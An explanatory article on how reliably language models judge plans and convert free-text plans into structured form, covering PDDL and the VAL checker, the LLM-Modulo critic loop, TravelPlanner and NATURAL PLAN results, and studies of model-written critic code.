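# Language models as critics and reformatters: how reliably they judge plans and turn free text into structured form

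## The jobs of a critic and a reformatter, and how their errors are counted

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with finding plans, which are sequences of actions meant to lead from a starting situation to a goal. For decades, planning programs could work only on problems that an expert had first written out in a formal language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take a request and return a plan, both in ordinary prose, but fluent text doesn't guarantee a working plan. People who build planning systems around these models therefore add a critic, which examines a proposed plan and either accepts it or reports what is wrong, and a reformatter, which turns free text into a structure that a program can read. Either one can be an ordinary program or a language model, sometimes the same model that wrote the plan.

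Researchers disagree about how well models do these jobs. The best-known position comes from Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Position* that language models cannot verify plans. They also reported, from a travel-planning system, that models had successfully written critics as programs and that models "reliably play the role of reformatter". These claims can all be true because verifying a plan is a different job from writing a program that checks it or reformatting text.

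### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

A language model can judge a plan's correctness directly. For example, a builder can give it a written plan for three days in Chicago on a budget of 900 dollars and ask whether the plan stays within the budget and whether every leg of the journey is possible. Any critic of correctness, whether a program or a model, is called a hard critic. It checks whether each action is possible, whether the plan reaches the goal and whether it keeps to the stated limits. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a simple version of this task. The prompt gives a plan and the rules of a block-stacking game in English, and the model has to classify the plan as valid or invalid. If a model also explains its verdict, the explanation needs its own grade. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam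 and Kambhampati, 2024) grades the two separately because a model can rightly reject a plan but give a false reason for doing so.

Now suppose the Chicago plan has dinner at the same restaurant all three nights. This breaks no stated limit, but most travellers would object. A model asked to notice this has to judge the plan's good sense directly. A component that does this is a commonsense critic, one kind of soft critic. Kambhampati and colleagues let models take this role, as stand-ins for the people who would see the plan, but don't let them act as hard critics. The right answer depends on people's unstated expectations, so a researcher who wants to score a commonsense critic usually has to ask people.

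The model can also write a program that judges plans in its place, such as a short Python function that adds up the prices and compares the total with 900. A bug in the program recurs on every plan that triggers it, but someone can read the code, test it and fix the bug once. Programs can also check commonsense rules, such as "no restaurant twice", as long as someone can state them.

A reformatter converts text into structured form without judging it. It takes a sentence like "we'll grab lunch near the museum, about twenty dollars each" and fills in a record with a day, a place and a cost, so that a program can add up the costs. If it enters 20 dollars instead of 40 for a party of two, the record still parses, but the budget check uses the wrong total. A faithful translation must mean the same as the original text, which is a much stricter requirement than being readable by a program. *Toward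 Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify what such systems do, identifies this gap in meaning as the main difficulty when models write formal planning problems.

### A three-block problem in PDDL

To measure how often a critic is wrong, researchers need to know which plans are correct. They usually determine this with PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard formal language for planning problems since 1998. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain lists the kinds of fact that can hold and the available actions, and it stays the same from problem to problem. The problem lists the objects, the facts true at the start and the goal.

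*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about plans, uses a small example from Blocksworld, a test domain in which a hand restacks blocks. Blocks a, b and c all lie on the table with nothing on top of them, and the hand is empty. In PDDL that makes seven facts: `(ontable a)` and `(clear a)`, the same pair for b and for c, and `(handempty)`. Anything the description leaves out counts as false, as Ewing and Greenwald (2026), in *Planning with PDDL*, explain in their course notes, so nobody has to write down that a is not on b. The goal is a tower: `(on a b)` and `(on b c)`. One of the four actions, picking a block up from the table, looks like this:

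```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (ontable ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The preconditions must all be true before the action can happen. The effects are the changes the action makes. Here, one fact becomes true (the hand holds the block) and three facts stop being true. Stacking one block on another works the same way. The hand must hold the first block, and the second must be clear.

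VAL is a program that checks a plan against such a description. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe how they first built it for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Their definition of a valid plan has two parts. The plan must be executable, meaning that each action's preconditions hold in the state the previous actions have produced, and the final state must satisfy the goal. Checking is then bookkeeping. For a correct plan it goes as follows:

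| Step | Action | Preconditions to look up | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up b | hand empty; b clear; b on table | hand holds b; a and c on table, both clear |
| 2 | stack b on c | hand holds b; c clear | b on c; hand empty; a and b clear |
| 3 | pick up a | hand empty; a clear; a on table | hand holds a; b on c; b clear |
| 4 | stack a on b | hand holds a; b clear | a on b; b on c; hand empty; a clear |

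Every lookup succeeds, both goal facts hold at the end, and VAL reports the plan as valid.

Swapping the two middle actions gives the plan "pick up b, pick up a, stack b on c, stack a on b", which looks much the same to a casual reader. Step 1 succeeds, but step 2 requires an empty hand, and the hand is holding b. VAL stops there and reports an unsatisfied precondition in `(pick-up a)`. If its repair advice is switched on, it adds that `(handempty)` would have to be true. Howey and colleagues point out that this advice identifies the missing condition but not an action that would make it true.

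Such slips are easy to make. One training prompt in *Teaching LLMs to Plan* correctly explains why a plan fails, but then gives a "correct sequence" that begins by stacking a on b and then picks up b, which is also impossible because a is on top of b.

VAL is a sound verifier, meaning that it never accepts a plan that is wrong *under the given rules*. Its verdicts are therefore only as good as those rules. In the version of Blocksworld that Ewing and Greenwald print, picking up a block does not delete the fact that the block is clear, so the rules, read literally, allow the hand to stack a block on itself. A checker that applied them faithfully would accept that move.

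### The LLM-Modulo loop

LLM-Modulo, a design by Kambhampati and colleagues, combines these pieces. A language model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan. Reformatters translate the plan into a form each critic can read, such as a list of PDDL actions for VAL or a table of costs for a budget checker. The critics check the plan and send the errors they find to a controller, which combines them into a backprompt, a new prompt stating that the last plan failed. The backprompt may give no reasons, one reason or all of them. The model then writes another plan, and the process repeats.

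The loop ends when at least all the hard critics accept the plan. In practice it also needs a limit, so the travel planner in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) stops when every critic agrees or after ten rounds. People help build the rules for a domain and fill gaps in a request, but Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the rounds for two reasons. Prompting a model repeatedly takes a lot of a person's time. It also risks the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up the answer from its questioner. In the same way, a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be the one solving the problem.

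The guarantee that any plan the loop returns is correct comes entirely from the hard critics, and it holds only if they are sound. An unreliable plan-writing model doesn't weaken this guarantee, because bad candidates fail the check, but the loop may not return a plan at all. Kambhampati and colleagues report that with VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82 per cent of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10 per cent in Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem with its words replaced. Any plan returned in either domain was correct under the rules, but the model was much worse at producing candidates in Mystery Blocksworld.

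Errors in two of the four jobs can undermine the guarantee. If a language model wrote the budget checker, the guarantee depends on that program having no bug that lets an overspent plan through. A reformatter translates the plan before the critic checks it, so even a sound critic certifies only the translation. If the translation is unfaithful, the critic has certified a plan that nobody proposed. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest checking the syntax of the conversion with a smaller loop of the same kind, which would catch a record that does not parse but not one that lists the lunch at half its price.

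In a self-critique loop, the same model writes the plan, judges it and revises it, without outside critics. The final answer is therefore only as trustworthy as the model's own judgments.

### Counting a critic's mistakes

A critic can go wrong in two ways. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, call it a false positive when the critic accepts a wrong plan. A false negative is then a correct plan that the critic rejects. Suppose, to have some invented numbers, that a critic examines 100 plans:

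| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 correct plans | 36 | 4 (false negatives) |
| 60 wrong plans | 12 (false positives) | 48 |

The false positive rate is 12 out of the 60 wrong plans, or 20 per cent. The false negative rate is 4 out of the 40 correct ones, or 10 per cent. Dividing the 12 false positives by all 100 plans would give 12 per cent, which understates how often the critic accepts a wrong plan. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 84 per cent here, but a useless critic can also score highly on it. If 90 of the 100 plans were wrong, a critic that rejected every plan without reading it would be 90 per cent accurate. It would also be sound, because it would never accept a wrong plan.

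In a loop, a false negative discards a good plan, and the next attempt may be worse, while a false positive ends the loop with a wrong answer. The risk of a false positive grows with every wrong plan the critic checks. If the false positive rate is 20 per cent and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the critic accepts at least one of five wrong plans is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

Many papers report precision and recall instead, and these depend on a choice. One class of plans has to be the "positive" one. Precision is the share of the critic's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the truly positive cases that the critic finds. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) treats a valid plan as the positive case. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), a study of household tasks, treats an error as the positive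 case. For the invented critic above the two conventions give these figures:

| Positive class | Precision | Recall | What recall amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 36/48 = 75% | 36/40 = 90% | 1 − false negative rate |
| Error found | 48/52 = 92% | 48/60 = 80% | 1 − false positive rate |

Both rows describe the same critic and the same plans. A reader who compared "90 per cent recall" from one paper with "80 per cent recall" from another would be comparing how rarely one critic rejects good plans with how often the other catches bad ones. Recall converts directly to an error rate, as the last column shows, but precision does not, because it also depends on how many of the plans were correct. If only 10 of the 100 plans were correct, the same error rates would produce 9 rightly accepted plans and 18 wrongly accepted ones, and the precision for valid plans would drop from 75 to 33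 per cent.

Two further details can make comparisons misleading. The household study counts single steps, so its recall is the share of faulty or missing steps that the critic flagged. Swapping which class counts as positive doesn't convert this into a rate over whole plans. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* has a third verdict, "unknown", and warns that counting unknowns as valid can inflate both accuracy and recall.

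### Is checking easier than planning?

Much of the early optimism about models as critics rested on an argument from computational complexity, the theory of how many steps a problem takes to solve. For many problems, checking a proposed answer takes far fewer steps than finding one. Colouring a map so that no neighbours match can take a long search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each border once. Similarly, checking the four-step plan for the block tower takes ten precondition lookups and two goal lookups, with no search. A model that often fails to write a correct plan might therefore still recognise one, and could improve its own attempts by judging them.

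Valmeekam and colleagues replied that complexity in this sense should be irrelevant to a model that does approximate retrieval, meaning that it produces text resembling its training data. Such a model does not run an efficient checking procedure just because one exists. Kambhampati and colleagues add that unless a model has trained on corrections as well as correct answers, there is no reason in advance to expect its criticisms to be even roughly relevant. The essay *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) suggests why others came to believe that models can verify their own answers. Many of the favourable reports concerned tasks for which nobody can write a sound verifier, and on those tasks a model can easily seem as good a critic as any.

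The reply is a good argument against the inference, but it doesn't show that models cannot check plans. It assumes that models work by retrieval, which describes some models better than others. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can go through the twelve lookups one at a time. Kambhampati and colleagues set aside step-by-step prompting and training in a footnote because they change the nature of the prompt or the training, but many newer models work this way. Models can also be trained on corrections. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* describes training Llama-3, a small open model, on precondition-by-precondition explanations and on VAL's verdicts about its own attempts. The share of 100 Blocksworld problems for which it wrote a valid plan rose from 28 to 94 per cent. This score measures how well the model writes plans, not how well it judges them, and the paper leaves self-verification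 to future work. Still, the result suggests that the missing "corrections data" was more a gap in training that people can fill than a fixed limit. How well a given model checks plans therefore has to be measured, and GPT-4's verdicts on block plans, map colourings and number puzzles were among the first to be tested systematically.

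## A travel planner with critics and a reformatter

The claim that language models reliably reformat plans and can write working critics for them came from an experiment in which programs did all the judging. In April and May 2024, researchers at Arizona State University used the LLM-Modulo loop to plan holidays, and *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* reports the results. The researchers took the travel requests, data and scoring rules from a public benchmark.

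### The benchmark and its thirteen rules

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 travel requests and a closed database of nearly four million records on flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. The easy requests are mostly for one traveller and set only a budget. Medium requests are for groups and add one demand to the budget, such as a room that allows smoking, and hard requests add three. Graduate students wrote a workable plan for every request. The researchers then used the cost of each plan to reset the budget, because their first budgets, set by formula, might have been too generous.

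A plan must satisfy up to thirteen rules. Five are hard constraints: the total budget, house rules, room type, cuisine and means of transport. The other eight are "commonsense" rules. The plan must use only places and flights in the database, include everything essential, keep each day's activities in that day's city, follow a sensible route, never repeat a restaurant, never repeat an attraction, avoid clashing forms of transport, and respect each lodging's minimum number of nights.

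Programs check all thirteen rules. Because the plans are written in prose, a language model first copies their details into JSON, a text format with labelled fields that programs can read. The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every rule that applies to them. When the Arizona researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for plans directly, its plans passed 85 per cent of the individual commonsense checks and 52 per cent of the hard ones, but only 4.4 per cent of the plans passed everything.

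The benchmark has a tool-use mode, in which the model has to look up flights and hotels itself, and a sole-planning mode, in which the prompt already contains the relevant records and the model only has to assemble them into a plan. The case study used the easier sole-planning mode on the benchmark's 180 validation requests.

### One request through the loop

The case study's example is an easy request. One traveller wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, from 13 to 15 March 2022, with a budget of $1,400 and no preferences about rooms, food or transport.

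The planning model receives this request, the records for the trip and a worked example. It writes an itinerary in prose, and a language model acting as reformatter converts the itinerary to JSON. A format critic then checks that the JSON parses and that no field is missing. This critic runs first because the others can't process malformed or incomplete JSON. The critics for the hard and commonsense constraints run next. The controller adds all the errors they find to the original prompt and requests another plan, for up to ten rounds.

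*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study by the same group, includes a failed attempt at this request. The planner was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and it wrote JSON directly, so there was no separate reformatter. For the first day it chose a 9:19 flight, two attractions, lunch at Exotic India, dinner at Twigly and a room called "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". The critics found two faults in the whole plan: the room broke the minimum-nights rule, and the breakfast on day 3 was invalid or missing from the data. The controller sent the planner the request, the rejected plan and the faults, and asked for a corrected version.

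Neither fault concerns the 1,400 dollars. Both break rules that TravelPlanner classes as commonsense, but a program can find them by comparing two numbers and looking up a name. Most travellers would wonder why their beach hotel was next to the Pratt Institute, which is in New York, but no critic objected because the database lists the room under Myrtle Beach.

### The scores, counted in plans

With 180 requests, each percentage converts easily into a number of plans:

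| Model and critics | Final pass rate | Plans out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, asked directly | 4.4% | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, all critics | 20.6% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, asked directly | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, all critics | 5% | 9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, commonsense critics only | 2.8% | 5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, hard critics only | 1.6% | 3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, format critic only | 1.1% | 2 |

(The results name the stronger model as GPT-4-Turbo, but the paper's list of resources gives gpt-4-0613, an earlier version of GPT-4, so it's not certain which one ran.)

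The improvement for GPT-4-Turbo is large, and bigger than any that prompting had achieved. Xie and colleagues tried three well-known prompting methods with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the best produced only one plan that passed. The results for loops with only one class of critic are much weaker evidence. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* concludes from them that commonsense critics help most and that the classes work better in combination. But the three variants differ by three plans at most, and the researchers ran them only with the weaker model. Low scores were also to be expected, since a loop with only hard critics, for example, stops as soon as the plan meets the budget and the other demands, whatever else is wrong with it.

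With commonsense critics alone, the number of GPT-3.5-Turbo's plans that satisfied every commonsense rule rose from 7 to 30. With hard-constraint critics alone, the number that satisfied every hard constraint rose only from 5 to 10. GPT-3.5-Turbo could apparently replace a repeated restaurant more easily than it could bring a whole trip under budget. In the full loop, the critics for cost, accommodation and the validity of the itinerary's information rejected plans most often.

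In GPT-4-Turbo's best run, the delivery rate was 100 per cent, so the other 143 requests also ended with a plan, but each of those plans broke at least one rule. LLM-Modulo's guarantee covers only plans that the critics have approved. A real travel service would have to hold back those 143 plans and tell about four customers in five that it had found nothing.

### Three more kinds of scheduling

The follow-up study repeated the experiment with newer models and added three sets of problems from *NATURAL PLAN* (2024), a benchmark that states scheduling problems in ordinary English. In Trip Planning, the model has to order visits to between three and ten cities so that the stays have the right length, the flights exist and the traveller is in the right city for any fixed event. Meeting Planning is about seeing as many friends as possible in a day, and Calendar Scheduling is about finding a time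 when everyone is free. Each cell gives the success rate with direct prompting and then with ten rounds of the loop:

| Problems | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (180) | 2.78% → 15% | 8.33% → 23.89% | 4.44% → 25% |
| Trip Planning (1,600) | 6.18% → 12.06% | 3.43% → 40% | 39.43% → 47% |
| Meeting Planning (1,000) | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
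| Calendar Scheduling (1,000) | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every cell shows a gain. The most striking is GPT-4o's rise from 3.43 to 40 per cent on Trip Planning, which is so large largely because GPT-4o started so low. *NATURAL PLAN* had already found GPT-4o at 3.7 per cent on these problems, while the older GPT-4 managed 31.1 per cent, and traced the failure to GPT-4o's trouble with flight connections and travel dates. Two of the three Trip Planning critics check for these errors by testing whether the flights exist and whether the stays have the right length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had less of this weakness, and the loop added less than eight points to its score.

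Gundawar and colleagues also varied the loop itself. In one variant, once a critic had rejected a room for its house rules, its type or its minimum stay, the controller deleted that room from the data in later prompts. In the Myrtle Beach example, the Brooklyn room would have disappeared after the first round. This raised GPT-4o's score on TravelPlanner from 21.11 to 36.11 per cent, so many of its failures probably came from choosing unsuitable rooms again. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved. (The unmodified loop scored 23.89 per cent in the main experiment and 21.11 per cent here, a difference of five plans between two runs of the same system.)

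Further tests used GPT-4o-mini on Calendar Scheduling. Telling the model only that its proposed time didn't work was consistently worse than listing the conflicts, but listing just the first conflict was about as good as listing all of them. Asking for several solutions at each step raised the score after ten rounds from 61.6 to 87.4 per cent. Both the content of the feedback and the number of attempts therefore contribute to the gains. The TravelPlanner results don't show how much each contributes, because they compare a single direct attempt with up to ten attempts with feedback.

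### Critics taken from the benchmark's own grader

The critics in both studies were the benchmarks' own scoring code. On TravelPlanner, the planner received feedback from this code after every draft, and the loop ended early only if a draft met the condition for passing the test.

That is fair, because LLM-Modulo assumes that someone has a correct checker. A travel company could write one for budgets and room rules, and would be wise to. *TravelEval* (2026), a later benchmark, describes a plan by Google's Gemini that gave its total cost as 2,930 yuan, just under the limit of 3,000. A few lines of code to add up the plan's own items would have shown that they came to 5,420 yuan, with 4,000 for the flights alone.

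Because the grader also serves as the critic, the scores measure how often a model can repair a plan when it receives a correct list of faults. They can't show how reliable the critics are, since critics copied from the benchmark necessarily agree with it. The comparison with direct prompting is also uneven. A model that gets one attempt is given only the instruction that its plan should "align with commonsense" and has to guess the eight rules in the scoring programs, while a model in the loop receives feedback on each rule it breaks.

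A critic that copies the grader perfectly still checks only what the grader tests. The aim in Meeting Planning is to see as many friends as possible, but apart from the format check, the only critic tests whether the planned meetings are feasible. A feasible plan to meet just one friend would pass it. The original Calendar Scheduling grader was too strict because it compared each answer with a single stored solution, although some problems had several. Gundawar and colleagues noticed this and rewrote the grader.

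The word "commonsense" calls for the same caution, because TravelPlanner's eight rules under that label cover only what someone could state in advance, which leaves a lot out. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) print a trip to Appleton, Wisconsin, that satisfies all the rules. Under "Morning/Afternoon" on the first day, it lists a flight that leaves at 22:51 and lands at 00:42, followed by check-in that "evening". No rule covers the time of day. The 2024 studies did not test whether a language model would notice such an error, because none of them used one as a commonsense critic.

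There is even less evidence on the reformatter. In the case study, conversion usually produced JSON that parsed. The format critic rejected GPT-3.5-Turbo's output more often than GPT-4-Turbo's, but the loop fixed these problems within the first few rounds. Nobody compared the JSON with the original prose, so the study can't show how often conversion changed a plan's meaning. The final pass rate can't reveal such changes either, because Kambhampati and colleagues describe using the structured plans for both the critics' feedback and the evaluation. If conversion introduced a wrong price, the budget critic and the grader would both use it. The follow-up study has no evidence on conversion because its models wrote in the required format from the start. Wu and colleagues, who later used TravelPlanner, checked the conversion step against human annotators but give no figure.

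The case study's appendix describes a second conversion task. The benchmark's 1,000 test requests lack the ready-made fields for budget, group size and trip length that the critics need, so the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo extract them from each request's text. If GPT-4-Turbo extracts the wrong budget, even a flawless budget critic will check plans against the wrong limit. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of this step, and it leaves an official run on the test set to future work.

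### How writing a critic became being a critic

In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues summarized the case study by writing that models can "successfully implement functions corresponding to hard critics" and to several commonsense critics. In that summary, they used the word "reliably" only for the reformatter. The wording in the case study itself is looser: both the extraction of critics and the reformatting "can be reliably operationalized".

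*A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) retells the result but leaves out the functions, which is an important change. According to the survey, the researchers found that models "reliably play the role of hard critics", as well as the roles of several commonsense critics and the reformatter.

A language model can implement the budget critic by writing a function once that adds up fares, meals and room charges, in which case it never needs to see a plan. If it instead plays the role of the critic, it reads each plan and works out the total itself, so it could get the sum right for the Myrtle Beach trip and wrong for the next one.

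The case study has some evidence for the claim about writing functions, since GPT-4-Turbo's versions of several critics matched the existing ones after small repairs. It has none for the claim about playing the role, because no language model in the study judged whether a plan was correct. The survey also says, in the same passage, that models cannot act as hard critics with soundness guarantees. This is compatible with the claim about playing the role, since a critic that was right 99 times in 100 would be reliable in the everyday sense without being sound. But that would be a new finding that needed its own measurements, and the survey's source contains only a program-writing exercise.

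### TravelPlanner in 2025 and 2026

The best results are now far above the 2024 scores, even with the same models. *TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2025) reached 91.1 per cent on the 180 validation requests with GPT-4o, compared with 23.89 per cent for GPT-4o in the LLM-Modulo loop. Its system relies much more on rules to build the plan. It narrows the database to relevant and consistent records, fixes the order of cities and the division of days early, and blocks later steps from breaking a constraint that the plan already satisfies. Chen and colleagues list a rival system at 93.3 per cent that translates the request into formal constraints and uses a solver, a program that searches for a solution, to find the plan. That design uses the model mainly for translation, so a misread request does more damage.

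*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) got better results still with an evolutionary search, in which Gemini 1.5 models explore many candidate plans and refine them. This solved over 95 per cent of the problems. Using the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on the rest raised the total to 100 per cent of the validation requests and 99.9 per cent of the test requests. *AutoRefine* (2026), which builds reusable skills and helper agents from records of earlier attempts, did less well, passing 80.56 per cent of 180 requests.

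Without such systems, even strong models did badly for a long time when they also had to look everything up. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, tested GPT-5 in the tool-use mode on the 1,000 test requests, and it produced a passing plan for 21.2 per cent of them. GPT-5 satisfied all the hard constraints in 71.1 per cent of its plans, but all the commonsense rules in only 23.4 per cent. The prompt states only the hard constraints, so many of its failures were breaches of rules it hadn't been told about.

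Models can learn those rules in training, before the test, instead of from feedback during it. Zhu and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-32B with rewards computed from the benchmark's checks, and its pass rate rose from 0.6 to 56.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of reward to bring a model with only 7 billion parameters to 62.8 per cent. Kimi-K2.5, which is more than a hundred times larger, reached 11.8 per cent without such training.

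*TREK* (2026), another travel benchmark, also uses a fixed program as its judge. But it includes requests that have no solution, and it classifies them by whether the route, the budget or a named entity makes them impossible. It also measures efficiency.

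## Checking programs written by language models

When a model writes a critic as a program, a builder can test the program before relying on it. The travel study's claim about critics is based on a small exercise of this kind, in which researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to write eight critics. Four checked hard constraints on room type, cuisine, budget and transport. The other four checked commonsense rules: complete information, no repeated restaurant, no repeated attraction, and valid entries throughout the itinerary. Each prompt gave the critic's purpose, the functions and data tables it could use, and the layout of the JSON plan.

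### The Budget critic

The Budget prompt, which *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* prints in full, is a request for a function named `get_total_cost`. The function receives one record per day, with the number of people, the city, the transport, the meals, the attractions and the accommodation. It can call `get_cost_of_transport` with a start, a destination and a means of travel, and look up prices in tables of restaurants, accommodation and flights. It has to add up the costs, allow for the size of the party and return the total. Comparing that total with the traveller's limit takes one more line of code.

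The difficult part is multiplying each price by the right number. Suppose five people each pay 100 dollars for a flight and 20 dollars for dinner, then stay one night in rooms that sleep two and cost 80 dollars per room. They need three rooms, so the total is 500 + 100 + 240 = 840 dollars. The accommodation table has a column for maximum occupancy, but the prompt has no instructions for using it. A function could run without an error message and still return the wrong total, such as 680 dollars if it booked one room for all five people or 200 dollars if it ignored the size of the party.

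The researchers compared GPT-4-Turbo's code with the benchmark's own and reported that "only minimal modifications were necessary". Their examples are corrections to syntax and function calls, where a compiler can find the errors automatically. They did not report how many errors there were or print the code, so nobody can tell whether GPT-4-Turbo also made mistakes a compiler would miss, like the single room. Gundawar and colleagues repeated the claim in their follow-up, again without a count. The comparison also required a correct critic, which someone asking a model to write one usually doesn't have.

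### A planning domain as a checker

In an earlier study, *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (May 2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write PDDL domains and counted the errors. VAL can use a correct domain to check any plan for any problem in that domain, so writing the domain amounts to writing a hard critic.

GPT-4 wrote one action at a time from a short English description. Whenever it introduced a new kind of fact, the fact went on a list that it could reuse for later actions. It then went through all the actions again with the complete list, because a later action can bring up something that matters for an earlier one. The action for opening furniture, for example, introduces the fact that some furniture opens, which GPT-4 might have overlooked until then. Graduate students who knew PDDL then marked every correction the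 domains needed:

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and conditions | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5-Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 | at least 218 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | at least 94 |

GPT-4 made about one error for every five items in the household domain, but only one for every 27 in Logistics and Tyreworld. Those two domains come from planning competitions, so GPT-4 may have seen published versions of them in training, whereas Guan and colleagues designed the household domain themselves.

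Only three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors. The other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects, and a compiler would have caught none of them. This is a reason to be cautious about the travel critics, whose only reported errors are in syntax and function calls.

GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors after 59 messages in ordinary English, such as one explaining that a robot can no longer pick up an item after mashing it. It needed one correction repeated and introduced new errors while making two others. GPT-3.5-Turbo could not correct everything and sometimes made things worse. Experts had found the errors, so this result shows how well GPT-4 carries out a correction once somebody has identified the problem. Guan and colleagues designed the system so that people who don't know PDDL could read each action in English, but they did not measure how many errors such readers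 would notice.

The corrected domains worked well as critics. VAL's feedback, limited to eight messages per task, raised GPT-4's success rate from 15 to 48 per cent on household tasks and from 0 to 33 per cent on Logistics tasks. A conventional planning program using the same domains solved 95 per cent of the household tasks and 100 per cent of the Logistics tasks, so the remaining failures came mostly from GPT-4's planning. GPT-4 often repeated a plan that had already been rejected. The conventional planner sometimes put a knife on a toaster for no reason, which GPT-4 rarely did. The domain had no rule against this, so a checker built from it would have accepted the move.

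### Short functions and the tests that repair them

In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for two Python functions instead of a PDDL domain. The successor function takes a state and returns every state one step away, and the goal test decides whether a state is a solution. Katz and colleagues used these functions in an ordinary search program to find plans, but the functions can also check a plan. Each step has to lead to one of the listed successors, and the last state has to pass the goal test.

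One of their examples is the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A state is the list of numbers still in play. From [6, 4] the player can reach [10] by adding or [24] by multiplying. GPT-4's goal test was two lines long:

```
def is_goal_state(state):
    return len(state) == 1 and state[0] == 24
```

A person who understood both the problem and the code told GPT-4 about any mistakes. GPT-4 needed an average of 2.2 to 3.8 exchanges to get both functions right, depending on the problem, and the minimum was two. Katz and colleagues repeated this five times and reported perfect scores for all five versions on 1,362 hands of the 24 Game, 20 small crosswords, 502 Blocksworld problems and 4,000 logic questions. The crosswords were easier than usual because each clue came with ten possible answers, including the right one. Each version solved all the Blocksworld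 problems in under ten seconds. The researchers estimated that asking GPT-4 to produce every state in the search would have taken about 14 days and cost over 1,000 dollars.

Katz and colleagues warn that a perfect score doesn't prove the code correct, because the test problems may not include the cases on which it fails. The 24 Game code they print fails on two kinds of case. Its successor function always subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it never gets from [6, 4] to [−2]. A search can still reach 24 by another route, but a checker built from this function would reject a correct solution that used a negative number along the way. The goal test rejects 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), a correct solution for the hand 3, 3, 8, 8, because rounding makes Python compute it as 23.99999999999999. Katz and colleagues report that one of the 1,362 hands has no solution, and a rounding error like this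 could be the reason.

In *Automating Thought of Search* (2024), Cao, Katz and colleagues replaced the person's feedback with unit tests, which are small checks with known answers. The goal test is checked first. In the 24 Game, for example, it must accept [24] and reject [24, 1]. Next, a search program runs the goal test and the successor function on a few example problems. It reports a failure if either function takes longer than a second, if the successor function alters the state it received, or if a move breaks a simple rule that someone has supplied for that domain. The rule for the 24 Game is that each move must reduce the count of numbers by one. Finally, the successor function must produce every successor listed in the tests. After each failure, the model receives the state that caused it and must explain the mistake before rewriting the function. It gets at most ten calls per function.

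The table shows the share of Blocksworld problems that the functions solved at each stage, averaged over five attempts. Each average excludes attempts that did not reach that stage.

| Model | First draft | After goal and soundness tests | After completeness tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 64% | 79% |
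| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | 83% |

The tests helped the weaker models most. GPT-4o's perfect first drafts were partly luck, since its first drafts averaged only 52 per cent in another set of runs. Those runs left out the domain-specific rule, but that rule can't affect a draft the model writes before any testing. Across all five domains, at least one of the five attempts usually ended with functions that solved every problem. Cao and colleagues could identify that attempt because they validated solutions separately, using VAL for Blocksworld. They state that a function can pass all the tests and still accept illegal moves or miss legal ones.

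### Rules left out, rules misread and unusual plans

Many of the errors in these studies are missing rules. In Blocksworld, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models wrote code for lifting one block off another, but the code checked only whether the block was clear, not whether the hand was empty. If the hand already held a block, that block vanished from the state when the new one replaced it. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in the household domain. Its action for picking up an object didn't account for anything stacked on top, although GPT-4 had already defined the facts needed to describe a stack.

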